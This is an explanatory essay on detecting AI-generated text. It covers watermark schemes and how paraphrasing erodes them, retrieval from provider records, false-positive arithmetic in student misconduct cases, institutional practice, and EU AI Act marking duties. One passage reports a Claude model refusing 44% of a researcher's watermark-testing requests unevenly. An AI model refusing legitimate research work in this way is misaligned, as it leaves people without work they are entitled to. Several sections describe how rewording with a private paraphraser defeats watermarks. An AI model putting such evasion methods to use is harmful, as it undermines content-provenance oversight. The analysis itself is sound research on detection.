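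Replacing one word can reset two positions, its own and the next, because whether a word counts as favoured depends on the word before it. Rewording can therefore reset half of the words by replacing fewer than half. But any phrase that the rewording leaves unchanged keeps its part of the watermark.

Krishna and colleagues measured how rewording affected watermark detection, using the same GPT-2 passages on which DetectGPT's detection rate fell below 5%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the watermark detector caught 100% of the original 300-token passages, 97.1% after the lightest rewording and 57.2% after the heaviest. It did better than every other detector in the experiment.

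In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested how much text it takes to detect the watermark. After GPT-3.5 or the 2023 paraphraser reworded the text, the AUROC stayed above 0.85 for 200-token passages and above 0.9 for 600-token ones. GPT-3.5 sometimes cut the length by more than half, which made detection harder by leaving fewer tokens to count.

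The researchers also asked 14 graduate students to try to remove the watermark by rewriting the text by hand, and offered prizes to the best. The students removed more of it than either machine did. Even so, the watermark was still detectable after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That is reassuring for long reports, but many school essays and nearly all social media posts are shorter.

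### Google's version

SynthID-Text, which Google applies to its Gemini chatbot, was the first text watermark used at scale. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes its method, which holds a tournament between tokens that the model has already proposed, rather than raising the scores of favoured tokens.

In the simplest version, the program draws two candidates for the next token using the model's probabilities. A secret function, which depends on the previous four tokens, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The program picks the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random. The full version repeats this over many rounds, usually 30 in the paper's experiments, with a different function for each round. To check a text, the detector averages the scores of the text's tokens. Watermarked text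 tends to score higher than text written without the key.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast", and the function gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. "Grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. After a different set of four tokens, the scores may be reversed. Averaged over all the possible scores, the watermark leaves each word's probability at 50%.

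To test whether users noticed the watermark, Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without it. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percentage points and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02, and neither difference was statistically significant. The watermark therefore seems to make responses hardly any worse for users.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that editing and paraphrasing weaken their watermark. Each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one word can disturb the scores at up to five positions. They also note that more advanced models tend to produce more predictable text, and that training on human preferences can have the same effect. Predictable text leaves fewer word choices in which to hide a watermark. The training that makes chatbots' usual style easy for ordinary detectors to recognise may therefore also weaken their watermarks.

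### Newer tests of reworded text

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly find larger losses than the 2023 follow-up suggests. *SAMark* (2026) tests the favoured-word scheme on a 24-billion-parameter model, using three ways of rewriting whole documents. *OpenMarkX* (2025) compares a new watermark with a version of the favoured-word scheme, and *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a new watermark on two models. The table shows detection rates at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

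| Study | Watermark | Caught after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| *SAMark* | Favoured-word | 78%, 64% or 29%, depending on the type of rewriting |
| *OpenMarkX* | Two watermarks | 25% and 32% after one paraphrase, 12% and 17% after three |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | New watermark on two models | 35% and 57% after one paraphrase |

In *OpenMarkX*, the new watermark had an AUROC of 0.90 after the 2023 paraphraser reworded the text, but neither watermark in the comparison had a detection rate above 32% after a current general-purpose model reworded it. These results aren't directly comparable because they come from different paraphrasers.

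Watermark detectors have one advantage over the ordinary detectors that mistook reworded human writing for machine text. A watermark detector looks for a particular key's pattern, so a paraphraser's own style shouldn't trigger it. In *WoE Wrote It?*, the detector flagged at most 1.1% of unwatermarked texts after the same model had paraphrased them.

The worst results come from *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026), which tested whether evidence from three watermarks would stand up in a US court. With two of the watermarks, rewording made the detectors miss every text they had previously caught. With the third, an open version of SynthID-Text, they missed 58 of 59 reworded versions.

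Tamim and Khan's results are weaker evidence than they seem, because their 846 usable rewordings came from only 30 original texts per watermark. The detectors had missed 70% to 83% of those originals before any rewording, leaving only 20 detectable originals in total. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98% of unaltered texts at the threshold Tamim and Khan used for the favoured-word scheme, so the watermarks in the 2026 test must have been unusually faint.

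Unigram, one of the three watermarks tested, uses the same list of favoured words throughout a text. This should make it harder to disturb by editing, because changing one word doesn't affect the next. But it could also bring back some unfairness. A writer with a small vocabulary repeats the same words, and if many of them happen to be on the favoured list, the whole essay will look watermarked. Unigram flagged none of the 237 reworded human texts in this test, but that doesn't show whether it would flag people who write with few words.

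Tamim and Khan also cite *WaterPark* (2025), a much larger comparison of ten watermarks. Moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single paraphrase by ChatGPT cut every watermark's detection rate to below 30%. These results are probably a better guide than Tamim and Khan's own experiment to what happens when a student asks another chatbot to reword an essay.

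*Watermarking* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that strong watermarking is impossible in general against an efficient attacker who can judge a text's quality and make suitable small changes to it.

### What a detected watermark proves

A watermark shows that a model chose some of the words in a text, but not whether the model came up with the ideas. Anthropic began adding a version of SynthID-Text to its Claude models in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

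Watermarks matter for non-native writers who ask a model for help with their English. According to Anthropic, a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. Correcting only grammar and punctuation may leave too few changes for a detector to find the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. That is right for translation, but the risk seems small for a light clean-up.

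A watermark check is unlikely to flag an essay that someone wrote unaided in plain English, but it can flag one that someone wrote in Spanish and had Claude translate. Whether using Claude this way breaks a rule depends on the school.

Anthropic also accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but argues that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That makes sense if a person did the rewriting, but text reworded by another model is still machine-written. The second model may also add its own watermark, so if every chatbot had one, rewording text with a chatbot would replace one watermark with another. Krishna and colleagues therefore expect a sophisticated evader to use a private paraphraser.

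### Searching a provider's records

Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval as a defence against their own paraphraser. It relies on rewording keeping a text's meaning:

1. The provider stores every text its model produces.
2. Software converts each stored text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When someone submits a text for checking, the software converts it in the same way and finds the stored text with the most similar vector.
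4. If the similarity is above a threshold, the service reports that the model produced the text.

For a submitted text with vector $\mathbf{y}'$ and stored vectors $\mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_N$, the score is the highest cosine similarity:

$$\text{score} = \max_{i}\frac{\mathbf{y}'\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}$$

An exact copy scores 1, and rewording lowers the score. A lower threshold catches more of the heavily reworded texts but also flags more people whose writing happens to resemble something in the records.

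BM25, an older search method that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, worked better than comparing meanings. With 9,000 stored answers from three models, BM25 found 95.2% of the most heavily reworded GPT-2 answers, while the meaning-based search found 75.4%. Rewording tends to keep names, dates and technical terms, which probably helps a word-based search find the original. The watermark detector caught 55.8% of the answers with the same level of rewording.

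The larger test used two sets of 15 million stored texts, one based on books and the other on Wikipedia. An unaltered copy always matches its own record, however large the collection. At a 1% false-positive rate, BM25 found 97.3% of the paraphrases in the book set and 80.4% in the Wikipedia set.

### Scale, short texts and common topics

A popular chatbot would store far more than fifteen million texts. Krishna and colleagues estimated that a provider with five million queries a day would store almost two billion in a year. As the collection grows, it becomes more likely to contain something close to what a person wrote independently. Keeping false positives at 1% then requires a stricter threshold, so the detector misses more paraphrases.

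Increasing the number of stored texts from 1 million to 15 million lowered the detection rate by only one percentage point for books but by almost ten for Wikipedia, from 90.0% to 80.4%. If the Wikipedia rate kept falling by the same amount with each fifteenfold increase, it would be around 63% at two billion texts. This is a crude extrapolation, and a better search method might avoid much of the loss, but nobody outside the large providers has enough stored text to test this.

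School essays could be a particularly hard case. When thousands of students get the same question about *Macbeth*, a provider may store thousands of similar answers, and an honest student who makes the usual points in the usual order may come close to one of them. Retrieval could therefore put people who make common points at greater risk of being wrongly flagged, even though it doesn't measure how predictable their wording is. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching only the outputs from the period when students were working on the assignment. That would shrink the collection, but it would still include the answers that other students had requested to the same question.

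Short texts are also hard to match to stored records. When the researchers searched two million stored texts using only the first 20 words of each paraphrase, they identified fewer than 25% of the paraphrases. Performance began to level off at around 50 words, so a search would be of little use for a comment or a brief product review.

Retrieval also works less well when someone puts a few machine-written passages into a longer human document, because the human text lowers the document's overall similarity to the stored text. In the 2023 follow-up on watermark reliability, retrieval matched or outperformed watermarking on paraphrased text but did worse on these mixed documents. A version of the watermark test that searches for the most suspicious stretch of text did much better on them.

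Storing and searching the records seems computationally manageable. For ChatGPT's traffic in 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that the records would take up five terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that each search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. A provider's data centre could search far faster.

### Human writing in the records

A match between an essay and a stored chatbot response doesn't show which text came first. Suppose a student writes an essay, asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, dislikes the result and submits the original. The corrected version is in the provider's records, and the student's own essay will match it almost perfectly. A watermark detector wouldn't flag the essay, because the chatbot chose none of its words.

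The same could happen to a journalist if a reader asked a chatbot to reword one of the journalist's articles. A provider could reduce these errors by also storing users' prompts and checking whether the text appeared in them. Publication dates would also clear many authors. But either check takes more investigation than a search that returns yes or no.

Models can also reproduce human writing from their training data. Krishna and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address, which a search of stored outputs would attribute to the model if it had already reproduced the speech for a user. They suggest also searching the training data to identify text the model has only repeated.

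The records are a privacy risk even if nobody sees them directly. A model's answers often contain details from the user's request, so someone could test guesses about another person's conversation by submitting likely texts to see which ones match. Krishna and colleagues recommend limiting the service to trusted users such as teachers, giving only yes-or-no answers and restricting the number of searches. These limits would also make it harder for evaders to keep revising a text until it passes.

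Storing less would protect privacy better, but it would weaken the method. In 2023, OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days even when users opted out of saved history. If a provider deletes a conversation after 30 days, a search can't find an essay that a student generated in September and submitted in December. Krishna and colleagues argue that detection could justify overriding a user's deletion request, but regulators and users may well not accept that.

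### Providers have to take part

Detecting a watermark requires the provider's key, and retrieval requires the provider's stored records. Each provider can check only for its own text, so a school that wants to cover ten providers' chatbots has to run ten checks. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, independently of the others, about 9.6% of honest essays will be flagged at least once. Watermark detectors can use much stricter thresholds, but they then miss more reworded text.

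Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the detector was in private preview in December 2026, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational institutions. A university may therefore be able to check an essay when the student who wrote it can't. Anthropic also warns that a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since paraphrasing, translation or heavy editing may have removed it.

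Outsiders can't easily confirm that a model's output is watermarked. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark by sending the model specially designed requests. The first ten versions of the test found no watermark in a model that Anthropic said had one, although the same method worked on a model that Desyatirikov had watermarked himself. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the result was officially inconclusive because the model refused 44% of the requests, and did so unevenly. When Anthropic later added watermarks to two comparison models, one of them developed a similar pattern, so the redesigned test had probably detected a real watermark. But it required thousands of responses and provided no way to check a particular essay.

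Openly released models are the biggest gap in both watermarking and stored records. Anyone can run one on their own computer, so there is no central record of what it writes, and the user can leave out the step that adds a watermark. The watermark in *OpenMarkX* is meant for such models, but after rewording, neither watermark compared in the paper was detectable in more than about a third of texts.

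Someone can also use an open model just to reword an essay from a watermarked chatbot. That weakens the chatbot's watermark without adding a new one, but the original essay stays in the provider's records for as long as the provider keeps them. If the open model writes the essay from the start, there is no record.

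## Can oversight of generated content rest on detection?

Institutions use detectors in three ways. A teacher may use a score to decide whether a student's essay was machine-written. An editor may use scores to choose which submissions to examine more closely. A researcher may use them to estimate how much of a large collection is machine-written, without identifying individual documents. Rewording and unequal false-positive rates cause different problems in each case.

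### Verdicts on one person's text

Suppose a university runs a detector on 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are machine-written. Honest students wrote the other 9,000, including 900 by students still learning English. It is fairly realistic to assume that a tenth of the essays are machine-written. In a 2026 survey by HEPI, a British think tank, 12% of UK undergraduates said they put AI-generated text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024.

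| | Machine essays caught | Honest learners flagged | Other honest writers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false positives | 900 | 9 | 81 | 91% |
| 20% detection after rewording, 1% false positives | 200 | 9 | 81 | 69% |
| 20% detection, 5% false positives for learners | 200 | 45 | 81 | 61% |

Rewording removes most of the correct accusations but leaves the number of false ones unchanged, so a flag becomes weaker evidence against anyone. In the last row, English learners are 10% of the honest writers but 36% of those wrongly accused.

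A panel deciding one student's case knows whether that student is a learner, so it needs the figure for that group. If learners are as likely as anyone else to submit machine text, 100 of the 1,000 machine-written essays are theirs, and the detector catches 20. It also flags 45 honest learners. So 20 of the 65 flagged learners, or 31%, are guilty, compared with 69% of other flagged students. A panel that treats flags on both groups alike will punish innocent learners far more often.

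These percentages are invented, and the best commercial products have had false-positive rates below 1% in recent tests. If the rate were 0.1% for everyone, the detector would wrongly flag nine honest essays, and 96% of its flags would be correct even after rewording. So the base-rate argument alone doesn't rule out relying on a very accurate detector.

It is much harder to know that the rate is that low for a particular university's students. Do mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments in which a detector made no false accusations. That result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, which would mean around 170 false accusations among 9,000 honest essays.

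At a 1% false-positive rate, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a person's style carries over from one essay to the next. The errors would then fall on fewer students, but some of those students would be flagged repeatedly. A second flag would look like confirmation of the first, even though the same features of the student's style caused both.

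A detector's score is also hard for an accused student to contest. CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, points out that a plagiarism checker can show the document an essay matches. A detector provides no comparable evidence. Its score cannot show whether a chatbot wrote a paragraph or only tidied one the student wrote, and a university's rules may treat these cases very differently.

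### Who gets caught

An average detection rate of 20% can hide a large difference between unedited and reworded text. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 machine-written essays are unedited chatbot text, and the detector catches 180 of them. Students have reworded the other 800 to avoid detection, and the detector catches 20. Nine out of ten correct flags are then for essays that nobody tried to disguise. The detector also wrongly flags 126 essays that people wrote themselves, more than six times the number of reworded essays it catches.

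Deterring students from using chatbots makes the detector's flags even less reliable. If the careless students stop, the only machine-written essays left are the 800 reworded ones, of which the detector catches 20. It still wrongly flags about 128 human-written essays, so only 14% of its flags are right, even though the software and threshold haven't changed. The university would see total flags fall from 326 to 148 and might reasonably conclude that the policy was working, though each flag would be less likely to be right.

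*Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* describes one instructor's experience of using a detector to enforce a policy against AI misuse. The instructor could catch careless misuse, but doesn't know whether other students misused AI less or hid it better. An unprecedented number of students dropped the courses in the first week, after hearing the policy, and the instructor's spring teaching evaluations were their lowest since 2019. Although the instructor thinks the detector works, they call the situation untenable and plan to move further away from writing assignments. This is one person's experience, and students might have dropped the courses for other reasons.

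Honest writers also change how they write to avoid being flagged. Johnston reports that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself. She now avoids certain words and sentence constructions, no longer uses em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that the inconsistency will look human.

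Deliberate mistakes may even help a writer get past a detector that responds to typicality, because they make wording less predictable. But a professional writer who adds them is making her prose worse to avoid being flagged. Learners of English are less able to adjust their style this way because they are still learning the language. Having a chatbot enrich their vocabulary got most learners' essays past the detectors of 2023, but it could well backfire with current ones.

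### What institutions have done

OpenAI withdrew its AI-text detector in July 2023, citing low accuracy, and had not released a new version by September 2025, according to Pellegrina and Helmy (2025) in *AI for scientific integrity*. They cite a 2023 comparison, based on questions from 32 university courses, in which the detector missed 49% of ChatGPT's unedited answers and 98% after a paraphrasing tool had reworded them.

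Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Turnitin had reported a false-positive rate of about 1%, and Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through its software the year before, so the university estimated that about 750 would have been wrongly flagged. That estimate assumes every paper was human-written; if a tenth had been machine-written, the number would have been 675. According to Do, several other American universities moved away from automated detection in the same period, and news reports from 2026 describe more doing so.

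The University of Kentucky has no institutional licence for a detector, and CELT recommends against using one in assessment, for reasons that go beyond accuracy. An instructor who pastes a student's essay into an outside website may be disclosing an education record protected by US privacy law. The essay is also the student's intellectual property, so sharing it with a company that has no contract with the university requires the student's consent. CELT also notes a growing record of students and families who allege that schools wrongly accused or punished them because of a detector's score. Some of these students may have been guilty, but the process can put the burden of proof on people who have never been through a misconduct case.

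Other educators have kept using detectors, including many of the US school teachers in the 2025 national survey. CELT acknowledges that some instructors use them carefully and openly as part of building trust with their students. Even if a university decides not to buy a licence, its staff may still use a free detector online, and those instructors may be the least likely to know its error rate.

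Publishers face a different problem, the volume of submissions. Johnston reports that *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily closed to new work. Its editor, Neil Clarke, estimates that his workload has risen by about 30%. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors if they check the findings. He also wants editors to reject suspicious work without accusing the writer.

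Rejecting a story without accusing its writer protects the writer's reputation, and an editor doesn't need proof to turn a story down. But a writer who never learns that detection software was involved in the decision can't contest the result. In McGraw's case, the client told her about the flags but says the reasons were experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. Neither can prove their account.

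In May 2026, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, compared the atmosphere around detectors to witch hunts. It also warned that readers may lose trust in publishers who let machine text through, so it sees harm in both kinds of error. In academic publishing, Pellegrina and Helmy recommend that journals offer detectors to editors and reviewers as optional aids, with training in interpreting the results, rather than require screening. They judge the tools not yet reliable enough to assess researchers' work.

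### Scans on request at Substack

On 21 July 2026, the chief executive of the newsletter platform Substack announced that readers could scan posts, notes, replies and comments with the detector Pangram. The tool estimates how much of a text was written by hand or with AI help, and covers texts of more than 100 words published from that day on. Only the person who requests a scan sees the result, according to *Against Claudefishing* (Best, 2026). Writers can add a statement about how they work, scan their drafts before publishing, and report and remove scans they believe are mistaken.

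This is a mild use of a detector, since Best presents the score as a way to help readers judge for themselves. Some writers still objected. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* quotes Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, who calls detectors "notoriously, wildly inaccurate" and warns that a single false accusation can do lasting harm to a writer's reputation. Her complaint about accuracy is out of date for Pangram's results on ordinary prose. Her warning about reputation is harder to dismiss, because a reader can post a screenshot of a private result.

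The minimum length helps only a little, because a comment of 110 words is still short. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR that the detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts.

Substack's safeguards for honest writers also help people trying to evade detection. Someone who can scan a draft before publishing can keep rewording it until it passes, and someone whose post is correctly flagged can remove the scan by calling it a mistake. Substack could prevent this only by making it harder for honest writers to avoid or remove a false flag. The feature probably works best at identifying writers who don't mind being identified or who never thought to check their drafts.

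### Using a detector as a filter

Defenders of detectors mostly propose using a product with a very low false-positive rate to decide which essays a person should look at, not punishing students on a score alone. The university would tell students about this in advance, explain the reason for any suspicion, and let them respond with drafts, a document's version history or a conversation about the argument. Do, who runs an education technology company and is critical of detectors, accepts them on roughly these terms. In Do's view, a score can justify a closer look but never a verdict, and universities should publish the false-positive rate they assume and consider it alongside their own number of submissions and share of international students.

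In the last row of the table, 200 of the 326 flags are right and 126 are wrong. Reviewers could talk to each flagged writer and read the drafts. If this clears 90% of the wrongly flagged writers but also clears 20% of the correctly flagged ones, the university upholds 160 correct flags and about 13 false ones. About 93% of the flags it upholds are then right, compared with 61% without the review.

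A university can't interview 10,000 students, so using a detector to choose whom to interview also saves a great deal of work. Among 326 essays picked at random, only about 33 would be machine-written. An essay the detector flags is about six times as likely to be machine-written as one picked at random.

Defenders can also say that without the software, teachers will still suspect students, and Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers were confident in their judgments but did no better than chance. If universities ignore machine-written essays, they disadvantage students who do their own work. Supervised exams would solve much of the problem, but timed writing is hard on people working in a second language. On this view, catching only careless students is still worthwhile, because otherwise submitting a chatbot's essay would take no effort.

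This is a good case, but it depends on reviewers judging independently of the score. CELT warns of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much authority, even among people who know its limits. If seeing the score leads reviewers to clear only half of the honest writers, 63 false accusations remain instead of 13, and 72% of the final decisions are right. A university could reduce this risk by hiding the scores from reviewers and also giving them some unflagged essays.

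Students can also fake evidence of their writing process by asking a chatbot for plausible early drafts or by slowly retyping its essay into a document that records every change. CELT doubts that any submitted work is immune to simulation and considers direct observation the only concrete way to verify whether a student used AI. It adds that asking for drafts and checkpoints burdens students with documentation and can take up too much of an instructor's time. An honest student who writes an essay in one sitting has little evidence of the process to show.

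The filter also chooses the wrong people if the aim is to deter those who reword. Here is who would face review in the example if the university reviewed the 326 flagged essays, or 326 essays picked at random:

| | Reviewed because flagged | Reviewed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, unedited | 180 | 7 |
| Machine-written, reworded | 20 | 26 |
| By honest learners | 45 | 29 |
| By other honest writers | 81 | 264 |

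The detector is far better than random selection at finding unedited chatbot text. But random selection finds slightly more of the reworded essays and puts fewer honest English learners under review. It puts many more honest students under review overall, though being picked at random is not an accusation. CELT mentions a related unfairness in detection, where some students' work gets heavy scrutiny while similar work by others gets none.

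With a better detector, one that had a false-positive rate of 0.1% for everybody, the filter would put only nine honest writers under review, and it would be hard to argue for random checks on grounds of fairness. But it would still miss 780 of the 800 reworded essays. A study of 160 academic papers that Johnston describes is more encouraging. Pangram correctly identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers in which a person had rewritten machine text. However, the people rewriting weren't necessarily trying to evade detection, and other tests found far higher miss rates after automated rewriting.

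The case for abandoning individual verdicts is strongest where the score is the main evidence and the penalty is serious. Nobody can tell a student how often that version of the detector is wrong about people who write as they do, and the student has no matching document to dispute. Reviewers can avoid this problem by relying on other evidence, such as drafts and a conversation with the student, but then the score is only used to decide whom to talk to. It adds little when the other evidence is convincing enough to punish someone, and it shouldn't make up the difference when that evidence falls short.

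### Estimating the share of machine text in a collection

It is possible to estimate how much of a collection is machine-written without judging any single document. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), led by the same researcher as the 2023 study of detector bias, did this for peer reviews at AI conferences. The method treats the collection as a mixture of two sources. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a text $x$ in human writing, $Q(x)$ its probability in machine writing and $\alpha$ the unknown share of machine text, the probability of seeing $x$ is

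$$(1-\alpha)P(x) + \alpha Q(x)$$

The researchers estimated $P$ from reviews written before ChatGPT and $Q$ from reviews that a language model wrote for the same kind of papers. They then looked for the $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most probable:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big]$$

The researchers couldn't calculate the probability of an entire review, so they looked at which adjectives it contained. Some, such as "commendable" and "meticulous", had become much more common after ChatGPT's release.

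Suppose, for example, that the word "commendable" appears in 1% of human reviews and 21% of machine-written ones. If 3% of the reviews at a new conference contain it, that is 2 percentage points above the human rate. The excess would be 20 points if every review were machine-written, so the estimated machine-written share is 10%.

The same word would be a poor detector for individual reviews. It is missing from 79% of the machine-written reviews, and people wrote 30% of the reviews that contain it. The estimate works because errors about individual reviews largely cancel out in a large collection. With 10,000 reviews, the margin of error on the 10% estimate is about 1.7 percentage points. With 100 reviews it is about 17 points, so a teacher couldn't use this method on one class.

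Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. They found no similar rise in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. Conference organisers could learn from these estimates that they had a problem, without accusing any reviewer. The results cover 2023 and early 2024, and the shares have very likely changed since.

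Rewording makes such estimates too low. Suppose that half of the machine-written reviews in the example have been reworded, and "commendable" is as rare in the reworded ones as in human writing. The word then appears in 2% of all reviews, and the estimate falls from 10% to 5%, although the true share hasn't changed. If more people learn to remove the telltale words every year, the estimated share could fall while the use of chatbots rises.

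The same thing happens if researchers count a detector's flags instead of words. They can correct the count for the detector's known errors:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate. In the university example, rewording cuts detection to 20% and the detector flags 290 of the 10,000 essays if everyone has a 1% false-positive rate. Researchers who still believed that it caught 90% would estimate that 2.1% of the essays were machine-written, when the true figure was 10%. Best repeats Pangram's own estimate that AI generates as much as 40% of the text on some social media platforms. If the detector misses much reworded text there, the true share is higher.

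The estimate can also be too high, because people who read a lot of machine text may pick up its vocabulary. If honest reviewers began using "commendable" in 2% of their reviews, the estimate in the first example would rise from 10% to 14.5%. Newer models may also overuse different words, so $Q$ needs regular updating.

Unequal false positives matter less for a whole collection than for an individual. With 90% detection, a 5% false-positive rate for the 900 honest learners would raise the estimated machine-written share of the 10,000 essays only from 10% to about 10.4%. But unequal false positives can badly distort comparisons between groups. If none of the learners had used a chatbot, the same calculation would still put the machine-written share of their essays at 4.5%, and a careless analyst could report this as a finding about foreign students.

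Researchers can correct much of this bias by using each group's own writing from before ChatGPT as the baseline for human text. That is easier for a collection of texts than for one accused person, who may have no old essays on file. A biased measure can therefore be acceptable for studying a collection but not for deciding a disciplinary case. Researchers can measure the bias across thousands of similar texts and subtract it from the total, but they can't correct a single student's flag this way.

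### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial without guessing from its style. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible.

Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A student's essay falls outside this duty because nobody publishes it for that purpose.

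These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), so the rule now covers both old and new systems. The deadline for making watermark detection interoperable is later, on 2 February 2027, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*.

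The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary and adds no obligations beyond the Act, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title. The code generally calls for two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. For free-form text the watermark is enough, because copying and pasting the text leaves the metadata behind.

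Very short text is exempt, but signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that the watermark may be less reliable at such lengths than in very long text. To compensate, they let providers restrict the matching detection tool to verified expert users, which might include a university but probably not an accused student.

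The code treats a provider's stored records as a supplement. The law firm PLMJ explains that logging, which it considers better suited to text than to images or sound, isn't enough on its own to meet the Act's requirements. The code therefore requires watermarks and makes stored records optional, even though searching stored records found reworded text better than watermarks did in the 2023 tests. That may still be the right choice, because storing everyone's conversations would harm privacy. Forensic detection, which generally means looking for signs of generation in unmarked content, is also optional under the code.

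This approach is much fairer to people who write in a second language than a style-based detector, because plain wording doesn't produce a watermark. The Commission's guidelines also give spelling and grammar correction as an example of standard editing that falls under an exception. Watermarks are still vulnerable to rewording. In the 2023 experiment where graduate students rewrote watermarked text by hand, the watermark became detectable again only after about 800 tokens on average, four times the code's minimum. The Act requires robustness only as far as is feasible, so a provider could comply fully even if its watermark disappears when another model rewords the text.

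Also, no detector can show that a publisher has broken the labelling rule. A newspaper doesn't have to label machine-written text on a public matter if a person has reviewed it or it is under editorial control. Even a perfect detector could show only that a model wrote an article, so a regulator would still have to ask the newspaper who had read it before it was published.
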